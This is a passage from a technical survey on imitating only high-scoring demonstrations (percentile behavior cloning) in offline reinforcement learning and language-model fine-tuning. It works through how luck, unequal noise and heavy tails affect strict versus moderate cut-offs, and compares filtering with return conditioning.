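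All the demonstrators in Key-to-Door were equally inept, but a clone can repeat an accidental walk over the key. Filtering can therefore help even when one policy produced all the data, if its actions vary enough to change the outcome. The medium policies in D4RL probably varied too little. A strict filter can also leave too few demonstrations to copy. Filtering kept about 3% of both Key-to-Door datasets, so the clone's success rate rose from 69.9% to 95.1% because it had about 300 successes to copy instead of 30.

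Another advantage of filtering by total return is that it ignores when the rewards arrived. Chen and colleagues changed the Hopper data so that each episode's whole return came at the last step. On the medium-replay data, CQL fell from 48.6 to 2.0 because it could no longer link the reward to the actions that produced it. The ranking of episodes stayed the same, so the filtered clone still scored 70.6.

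### How little luck there is in D4RL

These results may make strict filtering look better than it is, because little in D4RL happens by chance. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) describes the simulated robots as deterministic by default, so it adds random noise to their actions to study the effects of luck. With this noise added, methods designed to separate what an agent controls from what is outside its control generally beat the Decision Transformer, most clearly on the harder tasks.

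Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a theorem that shows why this matters. They study models that, like the Decision Transformer, act to match a requested return. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, α the smallest share of episodes from any starting point that achieve the requested return, and H the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most 1 point. The model then falls short of the requested return by at most

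ε(1/α + 2)H².

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive essentially the same result for %BC, with α as the chance of passing the filter. Tightening the filter from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 raises the term in brackets from 12 to 102, so the same amount of randomness can do more than eight times as much damage. If ε is zero, though, the whole expression is zero, however strict the filter. They note that none of the D4RL tasks they tested has random dynamics, so good results there are little evidence of how well a strict filter works when some episodes are lucky.

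The objection is sound, and the medium datasets answer only a small part of it. If returns in those datasets vary mostly by chance, the filter was selecting mostly on noise, and the clones scored about one point lower as a result. That kind of luck is harmless because it is unconnected to the actions a clone copies. A better defense of strict filtering would need to cover environments where luck affects the outcome directly.

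### Imitating success as a cautious improvement

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a result that covers them. It applies when each episode either succeeds or fails and the clone learns only from the successes. Suppose that in some situation the demonstrators' policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a). Let q(a) be the chance that the episode then ends in success, and let q̄ be the average of q over the policy's own choices. By Bayes' rule, the successful episodes contain action a with probability

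π₊(a) = π₀(a) · q(a) / q̄.

A policy that perfectly clones the successes follows π₊. An action that succeeds 20% more often than average becomes 20% more common, and an action that never succeeds disappears.

Russo shows that π₊ is also the exact solution of a trust-region problem, a type of problem familiar from reinforcement learning. Trust-region methods estimate how much each possible new policy would improve on the current one, and pick the best policy within a set distance of it, because the estimates become unreliable farther away. Here the distance between policies is the χ² divergence,

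χ² = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a),

and the data set the limit on it. That limit is what Russo calls the action-influence,

I = Var(q) / q̄²,

where the variance is over the actions the policy chooses. Action-influence is high if the choice of action makes a large difference to the chance of success, and zero if it makes none.

For a single decision, the proof is short. Let w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 be the relative change in how often a new policy chooses action a, and let g(a) = q(a)/q̄ − 1 be the relative advantage of a. With all averages weighted by π₀, the new policy's relative improvement in success rate is the average of w·g, its χ² distance from the old policy is the average of w², and the action-influence is the average of g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of w·g is at most the square root of the average of w² times the average of g². For any policy within the limit, the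 average of w² is at most the average of g², so the improvement is also at most the average of g². The policy π₊ has w = g, so it reaches this maximum.

Setting w = g also makes the improvement, the distance moved and the action-influence equal. In episodes with many decisions, this equality holds in every situation if the improvement is the gain from changing only the decision made there. Changing all the decisions raises the chance of success from any situation by a proportion at least as large as the action-influence there. Because the action-influence is a variance, it is never negative, so a perfect clone of the successes is never worse than the demonstrators, even where luck decides most outcomes.

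A clone of the successful demonstrations may be barely better than the demonstrators, as an example from Russo shows. A player chooses between two slot machines, which pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The demonstrators choose each machine half the time, so their success rate is 0.5. Of their successes, 49.5% came from the first machine and 50.5% from the second. A clone of the successes chooses the machines in those proportions, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always choosing the second machine would gain 0.005, a hundred times as much. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which equals the clone's relative improvement, as the identity states.

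Action-influence is closely related to reliability. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that q is the skill of a choice. The variance of the scores is then q̄(1 − q̄), the reliability is r = Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)), and

I = r(1 − q̄) / q̄.

In the slot-machine example r is 0.0001, so almost all of the variation in scores is luck, and the filter can achieve almost nothing. The formula also supports a strict definition of success, because at a given reliability, successes that occur 1% of the time allow 99 times as much relative improvement as successes that occur half the time. But reliability may fall as the definition becomes stricter.

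A researcher can use the identity to make a first estimate of the improvement without running the clone. The estimate comes from the χ² distance, which is calculated by comparing how often the clone and the original policy would choose each action in the situations that successful episodes passed through. If the clone hardly differs from the original, the filter selected little skill to copy.

Russo's guarantee applies when the clone reproduces the successful behavior exactly and "success" is what the researcher wants. The second condition fails in the gamble that pays 5 points one time in ten, where a clone of the winners earns the 5 points more often but has a lower average score. Keeping only the top few percent by return carries this risk whenever the goal is a high average.

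The first assumption fails to some degree in every real dataset. Russo bounds the resulting error in the success rate by √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the clone's excess training loss over a whole episode. M is the largest ratio, across all situations, between how often the successful episodes encounter a situation and how often a perfect clone would. It is large when the successes depended on lucky circumstances that the clone will rarely meet, and it equals 1 when every action has a fixed result.

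### Language models that learn from their own correct answers

In writing text, every action has a fixed result, because adding a given word to a passage always produces the same longer passage. If a program checks the answer and its verdict depends only on the text, luck has little effect on the score. A perfect imitator of a model's correct answers would be right every time on any problem the model sometimes solves. Real models fall short because they learn imperfectly and face new problems. Russo's bound is of limited use here because Δ adds up over the whole answer. An excess loss of 0.001 per word over a thousand words allows an error of up to 0.71 in the success rate.

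This kind of training is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model generates several answers to each question, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is one of the most widely used and least documented ways to tune a model to human preferences. In preference tuning, a reward model filters the answers, which brings back the noise of an imperfect rater. Checking answers against known solutions avoids most of that noise, though a checker that compares only final answers will also accept lucky guesses.

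Developers still train models this way in 2026. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for controlling agents in the physical world, describes using the method between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote four solutions per question, and the developers kept those whose final answers passed an automatic check. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the kept solutions and started the second stage from that copy.

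Training only on correct answers raises a lower bound on the success rate, which reinforcement learning tries to maximize directly. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, writes the new model's success rate as an average over the old model's answers. Each correct answer counts π/π₀ times, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and old models give it. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, replacing each ratio with 1 + log(π/π₀) gives the lower bound that training raises. The bound equals the success rate when the models are identical but can fall further below it as the new model changes, so the argument is strongest for small steps followed by fresh samples.

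Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT, a method that trains a model on frequent fresh samples of its own correct answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, drawn from a pool of about 860,000, and trained on the correct ones. They compared RAFT with PPO and GRPO, two kinds of reinforcement learning that also use wrong answers. PPO is a standard trust-region method. GRPO makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its problem and less likely if it scored below.

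A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training. RAFT raised this to 52.3%, PPO to 52.5% and GRPO to 56.3%. RAFT++, an improved version of RAFT that corrects for samples from a slightly older copy of the model and limits the size of each update, reached 56.1%. A smaller Llama model started at 13.1% and reached 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO. Discarding every failure thus lowered the average by less than a percentage point in both cases. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ model's answers had become much less varied, and Xiong and colleagues think it had stopped exploring other ways to solve the problems.

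The gap is larger with one batch of samples and few problems. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting puzzles, each with a single whole number as its answer. The original model wrote 192 answers to each of 100 puzzles, and Chaudhry trained a copy on all the correct ones. Chaudhry tried nine training settings for each set of puzzles and kept the best, but did not tune GRPO. GRPO used the same number of sampled answers on two of the three sets and somewhat more on the third.

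On new puzzles, the original model was right 67.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next word. After training on its own successes, it scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the set. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on every set, reaching between 74.3% and 78.8%. When Chaudhry drew fresh samples from the improved model in three rounds instead of one, the score rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of the gap to GRPO on that set. This estimate is rough, since evaluating the same model on a different computer could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

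The filter may have caused part of the weak result. In the set that mixed easy, medium and hard puzzles, 34 of the 100 were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from them. Getting an easy puzzle is a kind of luck, and a filter that compares answers across puzzles selects for it. GRPO compares only answers to the same puzzle, and most of its improvement came on hard puzzles. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers kept per puzzle might narrow the gap, and presents the result as a test of one recipe on one task.

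The difference between the two experiments fits the theory. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training only on successes encourages a model to stay close to the one that wrote them, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. Russo shows that drawing new samples after every small update turns the method into REINFORCE, a classic form of reinforcement learning. Someone with a fixed collection of human demonstrations cannot draw new ones, so their situation is closer to Chaudhry's single round than to RAFT.

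Discarding failed attempts also wastes more useful data when tasks are long. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) trained a programming agent on recorded attempts to fix software bugs, counting a fix as successful if it passed the project's tests. Discarding the failed attempts improved the agent's success rate by 2.4%. Keeping them improved it by 3.7% when a second language model marked the faulty steps and the agent was not trained to imitate those steps. Filtering helped, but many of the rejected attempts contained steps worth copying.

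## The case for a moderate cut-off

If luck is normally distributed and unrelated to skill, a stricter filter always raises the average skill of the demonstrations it keeps. People who favor a moderate cut-off doubt that luck in real data meets these conditions. Some players take more risks than others, and some routes through a game fail nine times out of ten but score very high on the tenth. Proponents argue that the players and routes with the most variable scores then fill the top of the ranking, so past some point a stricter filter selects for volatility instead of skill.

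### Steady and erratic players

Suppose half of the demonstrators are steady players with skill 1, whose noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are erratic players with skill 0, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the effect of raising the score threshold.

| Threshold | Kept fraction | Steady players who pass | Erratic players who pass | Mean skill |
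|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 84% | 40% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 16% | 23% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 16% | 0.13 |

A mild filter helps because it mostly removes the scores of erratic players, who get most of the worst scores. They also get most of the best scores, so a strict filter mostly keeps their scores. A score of 2 is two standard deviations above a steady player's average but only one above an erratic player's. Mean skill peaks at 0.68, when the filter keeps roughly 60 to 65% of the data. The top 9% are much less skilled on average than the unfiltered group.

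The top 9% have a low mean skill because the two groups differ in noise, not because of the total amount of noise. If all players had the same noise, with a variance equal to the average of the two groups' variances (a standard deviation of about 1.46), the scores would be just as reliable, with r still at about 0.1, but the top 9% would have a mean skill of 0.78 instead of 0.13.

A short calculation gives the point at which filtering becomes worse than doing nothing. Let the better group have skill v₁ and noise with standard deviation s₁, and the worse group have skill v₀ and a larger standard deviation s₀. Both groups pass equally often when the threshold is the same number z of standard deviations above each group's average, so that v₁ + z·s₁ = v₀ + z·s₀. Solving for z gives

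z = (v₁ − v₀) / (s₀ − s₁).

In the example, z is 0.67 and 25% of each group passes, so any filter that keeps less than 25% of the data does worse than no filter, whatever the sizes of the two groups. If the erratic players had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, z would be 2, and the filter would do harm only if it kept less than 2.3%. In the work of Yano and colleagues, the same ratio determines N*, the point at which choosing the best of N answers starts to fail, which equals exp(z²/2). So unequal noise matters at ordinary cut-offs only if the groups differ about as much in spread as they do in skill.

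A range of thresholds is also safe no matter how unequal the noise is. If noise is symmetric around zero, demonstrations with skill above the threshold pass at least half the time, and those with skill below it pass at most half the time. With two levels of skill, any threshold between them therefore favors the better group. In the example, these thresholds run from 0, which keeps 74% of the data, to 1, which keeps 40%. The danger begins when the threshold exceeds the best players' average score.

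### When the second best are better than the best

The organization theorist James March made a similar point about firms in 1991. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes his model, in which each of many competing firms draws its performance from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, regardless of its mean. Making a filter stricter has much the same effect as adding competitors.

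Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in 2012 in which nobody needs to take deliberate risks. A person's results depend on merit and on how strongly early results affect later ones. An early hit can make a musician famous, for example, and the fame helps sell the next record. The top performers are not the ablest if merit varies much less between people than the strength of this reinforcement does. March had argued that merit should vary little among people who have survived several rounds of selection, because they are all rather good. Exceptional results then come mostly from people for whom reinforcement was strong and who were lucky early on. The second best have the highest expected merit and future performance. *A normative theory of luck* notes that this can happen even without competition.

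Suppose that players play ten rounds, each ending in success or failure. Half of the players are able and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. Within each group, half of the players have independent rounds. For the others, each result after the first has a 90% chance of repeating the previous one and is otherwise drawn afresh at the player's usual success rate. Repetition leaves a player's average score unchanged but makes very high and very low scores far more common. Of the players with eight successes, 78% are able, compared with only 65% of those with ten, because 99% of the perfect records belong to players whose results tend to repeat.

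This supports a moderate cut-off less than it may appear to, because a looser filter keeps the perfect records and only dilutes them. Among everyone with at least eight successes, 68% are able, barely more than the 65% among those with perfect records. The same is true of the steady and erratic players. Keeping only scores between 0.5 and 1.5 would raise mean skill to 0.80, well above the 0.68 that the best simple cut-off achieves. If the second best are better, the obvious response is to discard the very top as well as the bottom.

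Some data from music fit the model. Liu analyzed 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, and acts that had charted between 22nd and 30th did best. Chart positions are a crude measure of merit, since fame also sells records, but fame should have favored the Top 20 acts.

Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, used an experiment on music downloads in which early popularity could influence later listeners. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality. It is harder for a song to reach a given share after a bad start than with early luck, but the final share does not show which songs had that luck.

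In the model, the trouble can occur below the very top. *A normative theory of luck* also reports an exploratory survey in which management and psychology academics voted for the papers with the most impact. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations could get fewer votes. The paper's explanation is that mediocre papers with strong reinforcement reach this middle range, while some better papers with bad early luck end up just below it. A moderate cut-off could fall in a similar range, so a cut-off is not safe just because it is moderate.

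### Selecting again and again on the same luck

Strict selection can also fail when noise is equal. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) assume that every firm draws its luck from the same distribution, whatever its skill. Their simulation has 50 firms, each with skill 0 or 1. A firm's performance is its skill plus a noise term that it draws once and keeps for life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

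With normal noise, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With noise from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a very heavy tail, the share rose at first and then fell back toward the initial 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

Surviving for a long time under these rules requires only a very high initial draw. Each new period applies a higher threshold to the same number, like tightening a filter on a fixed dataset. For the t-distribution in the simulation, the results of a single filter can be calculated exactly. A threshold of 1 keeps 37.5% of the initial population, and two-thirds of those are skilled, the highest share any threshold achieves. A threshold of 5 keeps 7%, of whom 55% are skilled, and a threshold of 10 keeps 3%, of whom 53% are skilled.

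Denrell and colleagues prove that, with two levels of skill, the share of survivors who are skilled returns to its starting value if and only if the noise is long-tailed. Noise is long-tailed if, for every fixed y, the chance that it exceeds c + y divided by the chance that it exceeds c approaches 1 as c grows. Someone who is already extremely lucky then has almost the same chance of reaching the threshold with or without an extra point of skill. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result, though only in one direction, for heavy-tailed noise and skill that varies continuously.

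If firms instead draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rises at every step, for any continuous noise distribution, because survival means passing many separate tests rather than the same one many times. The share can still fall in cases between these two. When Denrell and colleagues simulated luck that accumulates, with each period's draw added to all the earlier ones, the share of skilled firms eventually fell if each round removed enough firms.

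In imitation learning, a second filter is therefore much safer if it uses new scores, because a stricter cut-off on the old scores favors the same luck again. Researchers can get new scores by replaying the behavior from the top half of the demonstrations in new episodes, or by showing the top half of the answers to new raters.

Denrell and colleagues point out that the average performance of the survivors keeps rising even while their skill declines. An investor who owns the surviving firms may not care about the decline, since the firms' luck is permanent, but it matters to anyone who learns from them, as a clone does.

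### A gamble that always wins in the filtered data

A clone can also go wrong when a single demonstrator produced all the data, if some actions are riskier than others. In the three-action game from *You Can't Count on Luck*, the demonstrator chooses at random among a safe action worth 1 point and two gambles. One gamble gives 1 point half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other averages −5.

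Now keep only the episodes that returned exactly 1 point. All of the safe episodes qualify, and so do half of the episodes with the first gamble. Two-thirds of the kept episodes therefore contain the safe action and one-third contain the gamble. A clone that copies those proportions averages

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17,

although it could have had 1 point every time.

In the filtered data, the gamble never loses, so the data contain no evidence that it is a bad idea. No policy could produce such a dataset by playing the real game. More data of the same kind won't help, because the proportions stay the same. A Decision Transformer trained on 100,000 steps from this game averaged −0.02 at best. CQL averaged 1.0, as did ESPER, the paper's own method for correcting returns before training.

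A harder test used a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won about 60% of its games and CQL about 70%. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them made no difference.

These results show that selecting on luck lowers a clone's average score, but they don't show that a moderate cut-off solves the problem. A clone of all the data in the three-action game would average −2.17, so even the flawed filter was a large improvement. Suppose the second gamble also wins half the time and its prize is more than 1 point. The strictest filter would then keep only that gamble's wins, and its clone would average −5. If the filter instead kept every episode with at least 1 point, the clone would average about −1.4. This moderate filter does better than the strictest filter or no filter, but still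 far worse than the safe action.

### Sharper discrimination against worse alignment

Russo gives a formula for the benefit and the risk of a return threshold. It starts from a filter that rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps each episode with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so an episode with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being kept. Exactly cloning the kept episodes can never lower the average return, because Russo's guarantee for imitating successes applies to them. A threshold instead keeps every episode above a chosen return and discards the rest.

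Let q(a) be the average rescaled return after action a, and let q̃(a) be the chance that an episode with action a passes the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the filter multiplies the frequency of each action by q̃(a) divided by the average of q̃. The resulting gain in average return is the covariance of q and q̃ divided by the average of q̃. For the faithful filter, q̃ equals q, and the gain is the variance of q divided by its average. Dividing the first gain by the second gives

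gain from threshold / gain from faithful filter = √(Ĩ / I) × Corr(q, q̃).

Here, I is the action-influence, and Ĩ is the same quantity calculated from q̃. The square root measures how much more sharply the threshold distinguishes between actions. The correlation measures alignment, which is how well the chance of passing tracks the average return.

In the earlier game, half of the players choose a safe point and half choose a gamble that pays 5 points one time in ten. A faithful filter would raise the average return by 0.083. A threshold of 1 point discriminates 2.45 times as sharply as the faithful filter and has perfect alignment, so it raises the average return by 0.20. A threshold of 5 points discriminates 3 times as sharply as the faithful filter, but only gamblers can pass it, so its alignment is −1 and the average return falls by 0.25.

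Russo's example has 100 slot machines, which the demonstrator chooses with equal probability. One machine reliably pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but usually pay close to either 0 or 1. As the threshold rises, the clone at first improves much more than it would with faithful filtering, because the steady machine nearly always passes and the others mostly do not. At very high thresholds, the volatile machines pass more often than the steady one, so the clone becomes worse than the demonstrator.

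For these payout distributions, the calculated gain is greatest when the filter keeps about 27% of the plays, where it is between two and three times the gain from faithful filtering. The gain turns negative when the filter keeps less than about 12%, so a researcher who habitually keeps the top 10% would be doing harm. Even at its peak, the gain is small. The clone chooses the good machine only about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the demonstrator, and a single round of filtering cannot do much better when only one machine in a hundred is good.

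### Keeping the best few of a small batch

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, study a gentler filter for training language models that act over many steps. The method stores recent attempts at various tasks, draws a random batch of C of them, and trains the model to imitate the best K in the batch. It then repeats this with new batches. An average attempt sometimes lands in a weak batch and gets through, so the filter has no sharp edge. With C = 5 and K = 1, the best attempt in a large store gets five times the average weight, and the median attempt gets about 0.3 times the average weight instead of none.

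They show that such a filter has a bounded preference for risk. Consider an attempt with an average return of v and normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let t be the average return needed to get through, and let k measure how much that requirement varies from batch to batch. The filter then treats the attempt approximately as if it reliably returned

t + (v − t) · k / √(k² + σ²).

If σ is 0, this is v. As σ grows, it approaches t for any v, because an extremely noisy attempt passes about half the time, just like an attempt right at the threshold. With t = 0 and k = 1, an attempt that averages −1 counts as −1 if σ is 0 and as −0.32 if σ is 3. Noise therefore helps attempts that average below the threshold and hurts those that average above it.

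A stricter filter raises t. When K is much smaller than C, t is above the average of the stored attempts, and a very volatile attempt can count for more than a steady one that is better than average but below t. When K is at least half of C, t is at or below the average. The preference for volatility is bounded because volatility never makes an attempt count for more than t. If a method instead weights each attempt by the exponential of its return, normal noise adds σ²/2 to the attempt's apparent value, which grows without limit as the noise increases.

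de Vries and colleagues tested this on a slot-machine problem with a trap. The best machine averages 10, and another averages 0 but has a much higher variance. GRPO found the best machine even when the trap was very noisy, as long as the experimenters lowered its learning rate to keep it stable. The exponential version collapsed onto the trap the fastest. Follow the Winners withstood more noise than DPO, a popular method that trains on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. With enough noise, both ended up choosing among the machines at random, as the theory predicts for filters that look only at rank.

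A preference for risk can be useful while a model is still collecting data, since an uncertain option may turn out to be good. A model trained on a fixed set of recordings can't explore in this way. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable where much of the noise is irreducible.

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training failed when the filter was too loose. Keeping one or two of every five attempts worked about as well as PPO and GRPO. Keeping three raised the success rate to about 40% before it collapsed. An attempt at Sokoban either succeeds or fails, so when a batch has fewer than three successes, failures fill the remaining places and the model learns to imitate them. If 40% of the stored attempts succeed, 68% of batches have too few successes, and 37% of the attempts the model imitates are failures. Keeping only the best attempt reduces that share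 to 8%. As the success rate falls, more failures get through, which lowers it further. de Vries and colleagues attribute the collapse to small samples and report that larger batches and a larger store dampen it.

The same arithmetic applies to a fixed dataset with pass-or-fail scores. If 40% of the demonstrations succeeded, a third of those kept by a top-60% filter will be failures. The kept fraction should be no larger than the success rate. Sokoban's moves also have fixed results, so a looser filter had little luck to guard against.

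### Quantilizers and costs that nobody scored

Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for quantilizers supports limited selection for a reason unrelated to noise. Taylor was concerned about AI systems that pursue an imperfect goal too hard. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one.

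The safety argument is a one-line proof. Let c be any cost that is never negative, including costs that the designers did not think of. The quantilizer picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so

expected cost of quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of base distribution.

Top-percentile filtering has the same structure, with p in place of q, although it ranks by scores that include luck. Suppose one recorded drive in a thousand contains a dangerous maneuver that the score doesn't account for. At most 1% of the drives in the top 10% can contain it. The limit rises to 10% in the top 1% and to 100% in the top 0.1%. If the maneuver saves time and the score rewards speed, the true share may be close to the limit.

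The bound carries over to a perfect clone if each demonstration is a single decision or if every action has a fixed result. In longer episodes with random events, the clone encounters situations in different proportions from the filtered data, and the guarantee no longer holds in this simple form. The bound limits the harm at each level of selection, but choosing the best q also requires weighing that harm against the higher scores. If the base distribution is dangerous, even mild selection offers little safety.

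### What the argument depends on

A supporter of strict filtering can reply that most of these failures occur only when the noise depends on the demonstrator or the action. The simulated firms are an exception, since they all draw from the same distribution, but in that case the failure comes from the distribution's very heavy tail.

A stricter cut-off is better for data with little luck, such as the D4RL recordings or written answers that a program checks, because a moderate one mostly adds worse demonstrations. The argument for quantilizers is still a reason to use a moderate cut-off on such data, but only if the score leaves out something important.

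The reply is less convincing for human demonstrators, who differ in how much they gamble, and for learned raters. The reward-model scores that Yano and colleagues collected often followed the pattern of the steady and erratic players. Researchers rarely know how much the noise varies, because one score per demonstration is not enough to measure it. A moderate cut-off is therefore a reasonable precaution when enough demonstrations are good. But a clone trained this way cannot learn that a gamble usually loses, because the filter discards the low-scoring episodes that contain most of the evidence.

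## The case for keeping the low-scoring demonstrations

Low-scoring episodes provide evidence against bad gambles, and they also show what a game looks like, how it responds to each action and how to carry on after a mistake. Some researchers think that discarding this information does more harm than keeping the noise and poor play that come with it.

### Strict filters on Atari games

The best-known evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose strict filters had worked well on simulated robots. They also tested %BC on four Atari games, using 500,000 recorded moments, or 1% of what a learning agent saw during training. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs. Its last column is for the Decision Transformer, which used all the data and also received each episode's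 return as a label.

| Game | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | All data, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 ± 8.2 | 73.5 ± 6.4 | 108.2 ± 67.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 267.5 ± 97.5 |
| Pong | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 13.3 ± 2.7 | 72.7 ± 13.3 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 106.1 ± 8.1 |
| Qbert | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 13.8 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 15.4 ± 11.4 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 |

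In Breakout and Pong, the average score rose each time the filter kept more of the data. The Pong clone trained on the top 10% lost nearly every point, while the clone trained on all the data won by about 10 points on average. Qbert and Seaquest are weaker evidence, because the Qbert scores varied a lot between runs and every Seaquest clone was close to random play. Even in Breakout, the runs varied too much to show a clear difference between training on the top 40% and training on all the data.

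The number of recorded moments can't fully explain the pattern, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a shortage of data. Their medium-replay robot datasets were smaller than the Atari ones, yet the top 10% was enough for the robot tasks. This is probably because an Atari clone has to learn to read images, while a robot's situation is described by a short list of joint positions and speeds. Poor players see the same kinds of images as good ones, so their episodes can still help a clone learn to read them.

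The training procedure may also have made strict filtering look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues list a maximum of five passes through the data and used the same settings for every clone. If each clone made five passes, the one trained on the top 10% of the data received a tenth as many updates as the one trained on all of it. In that case, longer training might reduce its deficit.

### Discarding good demonstrations on a real robot

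*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) tested filtering on a physical robot arm. The demonstrations came from hand-written programs that mostly succeeded. In the hardest task, the arm had to pick up a heavy glass lid and place it on a chopping board. The score was the highest reward reached during an attempt, with a theoretical maximum of 1.15.

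Clones trained on the top 50% of the 616 demonstrations scored 0.723. Those trained on the top 70% and the top 90% both scored 0.789, and those trained on all of them scored 0.818. In the three easier tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared only the top 90% with the full data, and clones trained on the full data scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher in each task.

These differences are small compared with the variation between attempts. The standard deviation was 0.217 across 12 attempts with the top 50% and 0.185 across 36 attempts with the full data. The gap of 0.095 is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. All the comparisons favor keeping everything, but they show at most a small benefit.

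Such a benefit would be unsurprising here, because the filter may have had as few differences in skill to select for as in D4RL's medium datasets. The same programs produced good and bad scores, and Zhou and colleagues report that noise in the robot's controller and object tracking kept the programs from reaching the maximum score.

### Labeling demonstrations instead of discarding them

A model can learn from poor demonstrations without imitating them. In return conditioning, the method behind the Decision Transformer, the model trains on every episode and learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the return that the demonstrator went on to collect. When the model plays, the user requests a high return and subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives. Chen and colleagues requested about the highest return in the dataset for Breakout and about five times the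 highest for Seaquest.

In Breakout, the labeled model scored 267.5 and the plain clone of the same data scored 138.9. Both used the same network and settings, so the labels probably explain the gap. The labeled model also had a higher average than every filtered clone in Pong and Seaquest, though not in Qbert.

With unlimited data, return conditioning would have no advantage over cloning only the top-scoring episodes. The analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues implies that a perfectly trained model conditioned on a certain return acts like a perfect clone of only the episodes that achieved it, including those that did so through lucky gambles. Its benefit must therefore come from learning faster when high returns are scarce.

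Top-scoring demonstrations can be very scarce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which only the demonstrator's choices are random. It works like a choice between two corridors. Each step along the good corridor earns 1 point, but the demonstrator has only a one in ten chance of taking the next step, and otherwise earns nothing more. Each step along the poor corridor earns half a point, and the demonstrator continues half the time. A player who never stopped would earn twice as much in the good corridor.

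A return of at least 3 points takes three steps in the good corridor, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000, or six in the poor one, which has a chance of 1 in 64. If the demonstrator enters both equally often, about 94% of the episodes with at least 3 points come from the poor corridor. Only the good corridor can give a return above H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The chance of such a return is at most about 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps. To find the best policy, a filter may therefore need to keep a fraction of episodes that shrinks exponentially with episode length, and may need a dataset large enough to contain an episode with such a high return.

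This is a strong argument against relying on filters, but it also applies to return conditioning, since a request for any return below H/2 favors the poor corridor. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately, such as CQL, avoid this problem. They can learn that the good corridor is better from many short walks, even if none is complete. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a point moving toward a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. Return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return, because hardly any random walk in the data had one. They did well when the reward increased smoothly toward the goal, but not as well as a method that values individual steps.

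Return conditioning can use all N episodes, while %BC with kept fraction p uses only pN. In the bounds that Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive, the shortfall due to limited data is proportional to

- (1/(pN))^(1/4) for %BC,
- (1/α) · (1/N)^(1/4) for return conditioning,

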